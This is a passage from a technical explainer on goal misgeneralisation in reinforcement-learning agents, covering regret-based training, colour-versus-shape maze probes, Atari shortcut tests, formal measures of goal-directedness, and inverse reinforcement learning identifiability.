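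The researchers then tried to make the rare levels count for more. Their method uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return that the policy actually earns:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. Suppose training looks for a policy that does well against an adversary that always chooses the levels where the current policy has the most regret. In these mazes, the policy sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal everywhere and has zero regret. If training finds a policy whose regret against the adversary is at most ε, its average regret is at most ε on every possible mixture of levels, because the adversary could have chosen that mixture. This holds even if levels with the cheese outside the corner were very rare at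 the start.

Real training only approximates such an adversary. One method Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, called ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the variants on which the agent does badly. In most cases, these methods trained on distinguishing levels much more often than they would have by chance. With a 1% share of distinguishing levels, all of them prevented the failure in Cheese in the Corner, where domain randomisation needed about 10%. With exact regret values, ACCEL prevented the failure in all three gridworlds even at 0.001%.

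Those exact values came from an algorithm that solves each maze, which isn't available for most real tasks. The practical alternative treats the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level as the best possible one. But in Keys and Chests, if an agent has never opened more than one of three chests on a level and still opens one each time, the estimated regret is zero, although the agent could triple its reward. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests.

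A store of levels also can't repeat a level that was never added to it. In the main experiments, edits could make changes such as moving walls but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. Someone still had to make those edits possible and supply the correct reward on the resulting levels.

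An average over 256 levels can also hide a mixed result. Maps of the mouse's blind spots show that as training included more distinguishing levels, or used a better adversary, the mouse gradually became able to reach the cheese from more of the maze, often with some blind spots left. Each map describes only the first of eight agents trained in the same way, so the exact position of a blind spot may well be an accident of that agent. Even so, neither "cheese-seeker" nor "corner-seeker" fully describes a mouse with blind spots.

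### Colour or shape?

In all of these experiments, one of the competing goals is the intended one. A probe can also offer an agent two objects that each share one feature with its training goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. It had apparently learned to look for yellow things rather than lines.

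*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a problem with the images behind this result. The game shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels before the network receives it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. An agent may therefore have chosen the gem in some trials because it couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects, used 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, and trained a new agent. It still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

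The simpler mazes cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so the researchers could train more than 1,000 agents. They changed only the random seed between runs of the same experiment and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. As in CoinRun, they used an invisible object as the baseline. An agent seeking a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of trials already counts as a full preference.

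Most of the 100 agents trained to find a yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A preference for colour over shape can't explain the change, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

This happens because the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, for the same reward. If it relies on the red channel, a yellow gem stands out but a green line doesn't. If it relies on the green channel, both stand out, and the agent presumably chooses the line because it also has the right shape.

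Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea by removing the background textures, which they suspected of favouring one colour channel. Against a plain black background, 100 newly trained agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green line, though many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if they relied on the green channel. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, which leaves room for other causes. One agent preferred both lines to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to look for lines.

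The researchers trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one of them was good at reaching objects and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If they had trained only a handful of agents, they would almost certainly have missed it. If they had happened to train only that agent, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training procedure.

### What agents prefer after two rounds of training

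Brown and Young asked whether an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects follow a pattern, and whether its training history predicts that pattern. They used mazes of 8 × 8 squares and goal objects in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. Then they made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

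The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. In training, the agents had always been rewarded for reaching a single object, so they had never needed to choose consistently between two others.

To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

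$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. No set of scores would fit an agent that chose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices in the remaining quarter. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. That figure excludes pairs where the agent had almost no preference, and it is an average over nearly 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents' choices were thus largely consistent, but a network that responds more strongly to objects that more closely resemble its training goal could produce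 the same consistency.

Agents trained on one goal and then another often still valued features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more than they would have after the second stage of training alone, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than usual.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model called *latent policy gradients*. In this model, each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a target, and then stops. For a simple invented case, suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero, and training raises both features of a goal equally. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring:

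| Feature | After the red cross | After the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 |

At the start of the second stage, the red ring is already worth 2 because it is red. Training adds only 2 more, split between red and ring. If the agent had trained on the red ring alone, the ring shape would be worth 2 instead of 1. After this stage, the red cross is worth 5 and the red ring 4, so by the formula above the agent chooses its old goal 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the new one.

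The full model also allows some features to gain value faster than others, and allows training on one feature to affect another. Fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives tested. A version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well. The order matters in particular cases but explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

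Brown and Young also found that shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, which seems to contradict the gem experiment. They point to earlier evidence that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, tend to classify objects by shape. But the 2022 agent also had a convolutional network, so this tendency alone can't explain why the results differ.

Differences between the images are a more promising explanation. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object fills a 16 × 16 pixel square and the image is not downscaled, so its shape is easier to make out than that of the thin line in the 2022 maze. Their red, blue and green objects each use a single colour channel. In the 2022 maze, the yellow gem matched the yellow line in two channels, while the red line matched the yellow line in only one. This gave colour an advantage that had little to do with colour as humans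 see it.

The finding about shape is also an average. In the fitted model, where a higher number means that a feature influences choices more, the cross scores 8.9 and the ring and plus about 6.1 each. Blue and red score 4.8 and 4.5, ahead of the diamond at 3.5. Black scores lowest at 1.6, perhaps because the walls are also black. A researcher who had tested only diamonds might have concluded that colour matters at least as much as shape. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. They used enough sequences to make the overall patterns fairly credible, but the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek are a reason for caution about any individual agent's preferences.

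### Easier versions of familiar games

When an agent does badly on a probe, the new task may simply be harder than the old one. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule out this explanation by making the task easier. They took agents trained on Atari games and changed the games by overwriting values in the games' memory. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in one version all the cars stand still.

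The clearest case is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can use that paddle to work out where the ball is. Earlier researchers found that agents do this, and that their scores fall when the opponent disappears or behaves differently. In the new version of the game, the opponent stays still after returning the ball, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball. Maps showing which parts of the image influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could easily conclude that the agent plays as a person would.

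To check that the altered games were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People did much better on the altered version in 11 games and somewhat better in two. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game. On the altered versions, IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the others generally lost more.

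For the 15 games, Blüml and colleagues chose versions on which most agents were already doing badly and they expected people to do well, so the results do not show how often agents fail on easier tasks in general. Across a wider set of about 30 altered versions, every type of agent still lost performance, but IMPALA's average remained above that of expert human players on the original games, so an agent can rely on a shortcut and still play well without it.

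The team also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, as expected, because the list already identifies each object. Most of them still did much worse when the rules or the way objects moved changed. The best of these used decision trees and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

A lower score doesn't show what kind of shortcut the agent had learned. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must reach her child, and she earns points for reaching the child, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues report that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. Their easier version of the game removes the monkeys. An agent that does badly in that version may have been seeking monkeys, or it may have learned a routine that depended on the monkeys being there. If it was seeking monkeys,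 it had learned something the game rewards, unlike the mouse that ran to an empty corner.

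## When an agent fails a probe, does it have another goal or none?

An agent that fails a sound probe does not robustly pursue the intended goal, but the failure alone does not show what the agent is doing instead. When the goal moved to the centre of the 7 × 7 grid, the corner-seeker, which has another goal, and the fixed route, which has none, made exactly the same moves and both missed it. To call a failure goal misgeneralisation, a researcher therefore needs a criterion for when a policy is pursuing any goal. Several groups have proposed criteria, and the same mouse can have a goal under one and none under another.

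### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the thing's make-up, while one taking the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a thrown stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays go, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts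 a lot. So a policy can count as an agent in this sense without planning.

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* is described by a goal, and it mostly takes the actions that best serve that goal. Let τ be a *trajectory*, the record of what a system observed and did. As Langosco and colleagues set out the method, the probability of the trajectory under each kind of description is a weighted sum:

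$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

Each sum is a *mixture*, an average over many candidates. *R* runs over possible goals and *d* over possible devices, and the weights *w* express how plausible each candidate was beforehand. If agents and devices are equally plausible to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)+p_{\rm dev}(\tau)}$$

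Real agents make mistakes, so in the calculation an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the result is averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a mouse makes 12 moves through a maze, each the only best move towards one particular square. The average of (1 − ε)¹² is 1/13. With 50 equally likely goals, the agent mixture gives this path a probability of at least 1/650, compared with about 1 in 17 million for random moves. The observer does not need to know the mouse's goal or competence in advance. However, a device may explain the path even better if the mouse was only following a wall.

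Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a gridworld with four coloured balloons, the only candidate goals. The devices could react only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers are better predictions, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

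| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The slow path to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's, because a device would be unlikely to get there at all. An agent can therefore do badly and still have a goal. The random path is classified as a device's with probability 0.92, but the two probabilities have to add up to one even when both descriptions are poor, so a high probability doesn't mean that the device description is good. Choosing uniformly at random among four actions for 100 steps gives a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, so assuming random choices would have predicted the path better than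 either mixture did.

The choice of candidate goals can also decide whether the triangle is classed as an agent or a device. In one path, the triangle headed towards the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. When an agent had to keep a single goal throughout, the agent mixture scored 92.14 and the device mixture 64.49. The lower score wins, so the triangle was classed as a device by a wide margin. When the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score for the same path fell to 30.30 and the verdict reversed.

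### Sorting failures with the two mixtures

Langosco and colleagues made this calculation part of their definition. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the changed environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is greater than $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. To check that the definition sorts failures correctly, they generated four kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid with walls. They produced the paths with hand-written rules and trained no agents, so the results test the definition rather than a learned policy. The candidate goals were every accessible square and the current goal position, wherever it lay. The devices reacted only to whether the cell they faced was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

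| Path | −ln p(agent) | −ln p(device) | Reported probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: reaches the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved: goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved: loses its memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Both moved: reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

To get from the first two numbers to the third, subtract them and undo the logarithm. If *a* is the agent score and *b* the device score, the probability of an agent is

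$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,a-b}}$$

When the goal moved and the policy went to the goal's old position, the gap was 15.9, so the odds in favour of an agent are about 8 million to 1. The policy got little reward but was clearly pursuing a goal, which makes this goal misgeneralisation. The training path has a gap of 15.1, for odds of about 3.6 million to 1, and the robust policy has a gap of 20, for odds of about 485 million to 1.

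With the memorised route, the device description does better by 3, which gives a probability of 0.047 rather than the reported 0.0674. Rounding is enough to explain the difference. Because 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the exact gap could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and a gap of 2.63 gives 0.0674.

This verdict is also much weaker than the others, with odds of only about 14 to 1. To imitate a policy lost without its usual route, the simulated policy moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed that route, in which case it followed it to the goal. Fifty random choices among four actions give a score of 69.3, so the device mixture did about as well as guessing. The row shows that none of the candidate goals explains the path, but not that any particular device does. A real network in an unfamiliar place also might not move at random. The fixed route on the 7 × 7 grid went up and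 then right from its new start in Probe A, which is a shortest path to the corner, so this calculation could easily misclassify it as an agent.

The training path's score overstates the evidence that the policy seeks a goal. In the set-up that Langosco and colleagues describe, the start and the goal are both fixed in training, so a memorised list of moves would produce the same path as a goal-seeking policy. (Their simulation drew random starts for this row, but a shortest path from the usual start would score about the same.) The list was never a candidate to compare with the agent description, because a device that reacts only to the cell in front of it can't count its moves.

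Adding memorised lists of moves to the devices would not be enough to fix this. There are about a billion lists of 15 moves, and if all are equally likely beforehand, together they predict a path no better than chance. But once a researcher has watched one training run, the hypothesis that the agent will repeat that route predicts the next run from the same start with certainty. No hypothesis about the agent's goal can predict that run better, so only a run from a new start can provide evidence against memorisation.

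A researcher who chooses from a list of candidate goals can also mistake the place where an agent got stuck for its goal. In Probe C, the compass ended at (4,7), blocked by the wall. Its six moves are a shortest path to that square, so if the candidates are fixed squares, (4,7) fits best. Combining this path with the one from training prevents the mistake, because the compass went to the top-right corner in training and no single square explains both paths.

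Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights over goals are generally hard to choose and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They did not calculate the mixtures for their CoinRun or maze agents, and inferred those agents' goals from behaviour instead.

### How much does a goal help prediction?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but treats the difference between agent and device as a matter of degree. It measures how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming that the policy pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The goal is a *utility function U*, which assigns a number to each outcome.

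To make predictions from a utility function, the observer needs to know how well the policy pursues it, since a clumsy agent and a skilful one act differently. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything about its behaviour beyond its success. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, hence the name *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. If $\Pi_U^{\rm me}$ is the resulting set of model policies, the score of a policy π is

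$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\rm me}\in\Pi_U^{\rm me}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi^{\rm me}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

*D* ranges over the policy's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of possible actions. The first logarithm is large when the model predicted the action well, and subtracting the second removes the score that random guessing would get.

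For example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives an 80% probability to the direction of the cheese, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Guessing between the two directions gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its actions are equally predictable from the cheese's position. A policy can therefore have a low reward and a high score for the intended goal, which would mean that it systematically avoids the goal.

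Suppose a mouse always goes right. If the cheese is also always on the right, the mouse's score with respect to getting cheese is 0.69. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, that score falls to 0, while the score with respect to ending up on the right remains 0.69. The drop in the first score shows that the mouse isn't seeking cheese. The second score suggests that its goal is to end up on the right, but a mouse that could only turn right would get the same score.

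This example uses *known utility*, where the researcher specifies the goal. With *unknown utility*, the researcher specifies a class of goals, and the score is the highest that any goal in the class achieves:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{U\in\mathcal U}\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

If a policy that fails a probe scores low for the intended goal and high for another goal, that would suggest it has the other goal. Low scores for every goal considered would suggest that it has none of them.

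MacDermott and colleagues calculated both scores in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the top-right corner without stepping onto the cliff that runs between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its move would take it. It gets a reward of +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-goal score, the candidate goals were all the functions of the agent's state that a small neural network could express. They first took a policy that was optimal for the environment's reward and replaced a growing share of its moves with random ones.

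| Share of random moves | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should for a policy that increasingly moves at random. But the gap between the columns shows that another utility function predicts these policies far better than the environment's reward, which they pursue by construction apart from their random moves. A researcher who took a low known score and a high unknown one as proof of a different goal would be wrong here. The gap probably arises because a maximum-entropy policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than harmless ones, whereas these policies step towards the cliff at random as readily as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' ε describes that sort of mistake better.

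In the second experiment, every policy was optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal region grows, more policies reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it. The known score falls by about half, though it rises slightly at the last step. The policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its path better than the wider goal for which the researchers made it optimal. The unknown score therefore stays high. With a single goal square, the unknown score is lower than the known one. This can happen because the search over neural networks may miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound.

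The choice of class matters even more in extreme cases. If utility may depend on the actions themselves, any policy that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the highest possible score, because its goal can be defined as doing exactly what it does. If the class leaves out the policy's actual goal, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. They also warn that the score describes behaviour only in the situations the policy encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first steps lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment.

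### Would the policy adapt?

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues use this example in *Discovering Agents* (2022) to argue that a method that considers only what a system actually does, such as Orseau and colleagues', can mistake accidental success for agency. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

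Their example is a mouse on three squares in a row, starting in the middle. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the experimenter then makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way, a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese should start choosing left.

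The difficulty is the phrase "knows about". Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before the policy is settled from changes made afterwards. An earlier change lasts through many episodes, so the mouse can learn about it, and the experimenter looks at the policy it ends up with. A later change affects a single episode after learning has finished, so the mouse cannot adjust its policy. Their definition concerns earlier changes, but a probe is a later change because it allows no further training.

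Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition of an agent excludes an existing thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. They count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, they count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

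On this view, a mouse that runs to the empty corner is not an agent, and neither is a trained mouse that always finds the cheese. If a researcher reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the mouse right, a frozen network without memory would go the wrong way whatever its goal was. Further training could correct this, but it would not show what the original mouse was seeking. A policy with memory might be an exception if it detected the reversal within an episode and compensated.

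The keys-and-chests game shows that what is a means for the training process may not be merely a means for the trained agent. To distinguish a goal from a means, Kenton and colleagues suggest cutting the link between them. Suppose the icy mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese. If the mouse would then no longer respond to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means. Likewise, an agent trained in a game where chests opened without keys would have no reason to collect keys, so keys are a means for the training process. Yet the agent that Langosco and colleagues had already trained went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

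The definition fits the training process better than it fits a finished policy. When interpreting a probe, it is more useful to ask whether the policy changes its means to reach the same outcome. This is a weaker sense of being goal-directed, and a frozen policy can meet it.

Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure recovers the correct decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can change every relevant part of the environment. The procedure can find a goal only among the variables in the researcher's model. If the model records whether the mouse gets the cheese but not where it ends up, the procedure can't identify the corner as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that one can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for the rules of its environment, and that the procedure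 finds an agent only when the description includes those variables.

### Is the goal only in the eye of the observer?

All three methods depend on what the researcher considers, so they may not measure a property of the policy at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

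In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, no behaviour could reveal a goal. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one wandering at random. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't distinguish a mouse that wants to reach the black hole from one that doesn't care. They point out that MEG is zero for every possible behaviour in the maze without cheese, so a zero there isn't evidence that the mouse is uninterested. They are right, but this is a defect of the test situation. Every outcome has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the researcher needs a maze with cheese in it.

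Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat now or save the cheese for later. One can always add another condition to a goal, so no finite set of mazes will test them all.

Rajcic and Søgaard also question whether looking inside a network would answer this. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two point-classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but this classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they allow that the second classifier may have been unsuited to the job. The result is also weak evidence about agents, since classifying points does not require changing methods to reach an outcome.

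Other work on the intentional stance supports their scepticism. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises the stance as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that the formal conditions for treating a system as if it updated beliefs by Bayes' rule are relatively weak, and that even simple systems such as thermostats belong in the study of agency. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), argues that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and expresses doubt that we can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

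The best way to judge a goal attribution is by its predictions. A researcher can use some probes to choose between descriptions of a policy, then write down what each description predicts for other probes before running them. After Probe B, for example, "it seeks the corner" and "it repeats its route" fit the results equally well. In Probe C, a corner-seeker that moves vertically first when it has a choice should go around the wall by one particular path of 15 moves. Random moves would produce that path about once in a billion attempts, and two observers will calculate the same odds even if they disagree about whether the policy "really" wants the corner. If the agent takes that path, the researcher has good reason to keep the corner-seeking description.

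MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that true goals may predict behaviour well across changes of environment, while spurious ones predict it only in a particular setting. The description "it moves right" passed such a test at CoinRun's permeable wall, where "it goes to the wall" failed. Brown and Young's scores also predicted agents' choices between pairs of objects that had not been used to calculate the scores.

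Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this. They allow that several attributions may be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context, and they do not object to using the measures as practical tools. The researcher still chooses the descriptions and probes, and the probes cannot distinguish two goals that predict the same actions in every one of them. This identifiability problem also affects agents that pass.

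Prediction can also support the conclusion that a policy has no goal. It isn't enough that the policy fits every goal on a list poorly, because the list may be too short. The case is much stronger when a device description successfully predicts the policy's behavior. Suppose the agent in Probe C pushes against the wall three times, turns right and ends at (4,7), exactly as its old sequence of moves predicts. The researcher then has good reason to say that the agent was repeating a routine, rather than just that its goal is unknown.

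## When an agent passes every probe, which goal may be attributed to it?

Of the four policies on the 7 × 7 grid, only the planner reached the goal in all three probes. Suppose a trained agent does the same, and the goal tile was green throughout training and the probes. These results rule out the other three policies, but they don't distinguish "reach the green tile" from "reach the rewarded tile", because both goals have led to the same square in every level so far. To test which goal the agent has, a researcher could place two tiles at equal distances from the start, a green one that brings no reward and a blue one that does.

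The blue tile would also need some visible mark. Policies of this kind don't observe the reward, which only the training procedure uses, so if colour alone had distinguished the rewarded tile, the agent couldn't recognise it in a new colour. If the designer had always painted a star on the rewarded tile, the candidate goals would be "reach the green tile" and "reach the starred tile", and a choice between a plain green tile and a starred blue one would tell them apart.

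Probes cannot distinguish between features that always appeared together on the goal tile. If the tile had eight such features and the agent pursued only one of them, three probes could identify it by dividing the remaining candidates evenly between two tiles each time. A thousand features would need only ten probes. Features that the researcher never thought to list are a harder problem. If the agent passes every probe, the researcher can reasonably say that it goes to the green, starred tile, and takes detours to get there, over the range of starts, positions and walls tested. To say which feature the agent pursues, the researcher needs a probe that puts the features on different tiles.

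### What more environments can settle

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Most work in this field observes the agent in a single environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an experimenter can learn by choosing several environments and watching the same agent in each. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, and they write its reward function as a list *R* with one number per state. By an older theorem of Ng and Russell, a reward function fits the observed policy π exactly when, for every action *a*,

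$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the total discounted reward that the policy collects, on average, from each state. The inequality therefore means that switching to another action for one step would not increase this reward. Each new environment adds more inequalities, so the set of reward functions that satisfy all of them can shrink but not grow.

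Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why this set still contains more than one reward function. *Experimental unidentifiability* means that two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those tried so far. In their example, an agent always takes a shortest path to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value square *y* a little and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. A maze with different walls shows that *y* matters. Another shows that the agent prefers *y* if *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11. If the agent stays wherever it arrives and discounts each step by a factor of 0.8, choosing *y* at 4 steps over *x* at 11 means that *y* is worth more than 0.8⁷ (about 0.21) times as much as *x*.

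No experiment can remove *representational unidentifiability*. In Amin and Singh's setting, the agent never stops collecting reward, so multiplying all rewards by a positive number α, or adding the same constant *c* to each, doesn't change which policy is optimal. *R* and α*R* + *c* are therefore indistinguishable, which Amin and Singh consider harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. But the constant does matter in a maze where the episode ends on arrival. In Brown and Young's mazes, adding 0.2 to every reward would turn a penalty of 0.1 per move into a gain of 0.1, and the best policy would be to wander and arrive only on the last of the 200 moves.

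A constant reward function is also consistent with every experiment, because any behavior is optimal for an agent that values all states equally. Amin and Singh exclude this case from what they require of a method. In practice, the likelihood ratio justifies excluding it, because an indifferent agent that chooses its moves at random has only a tiny chance of walking to the goal tile in every probe.

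An experimenter who can connect states in any way can eliminate experimental unidentifiability entirely, and quickly. First, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in a state and moving to its partner, which shows which of the two the agent values more. One experiment can test all the pairs, so each experiment rules out half of the remaining candidates for the most valued state. The same procedure finds the least valued state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. By adjusting the odds, the experimenter can place each state on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 49 squares of the small grid, this takes 19 experiments: 6 to find the best square, 6 to find the worst and 7 to place the rest to within 0.01. However, each experiment has to reveal the agent's choice in every state,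 and an experimenter who can only build walls can't make squares in different corners adjacent.

The tie between the green tile and the starred tile arises from the environment used in the experiment, so another environment can break it. But the method assigns rewards only to states the researcher has defined. If a state records only the agent's position, no choice of walls will reveal a preference for green. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, both to overcome unidentifiability and to generalise to new tasks.

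### A goal and the way an agent pursues it

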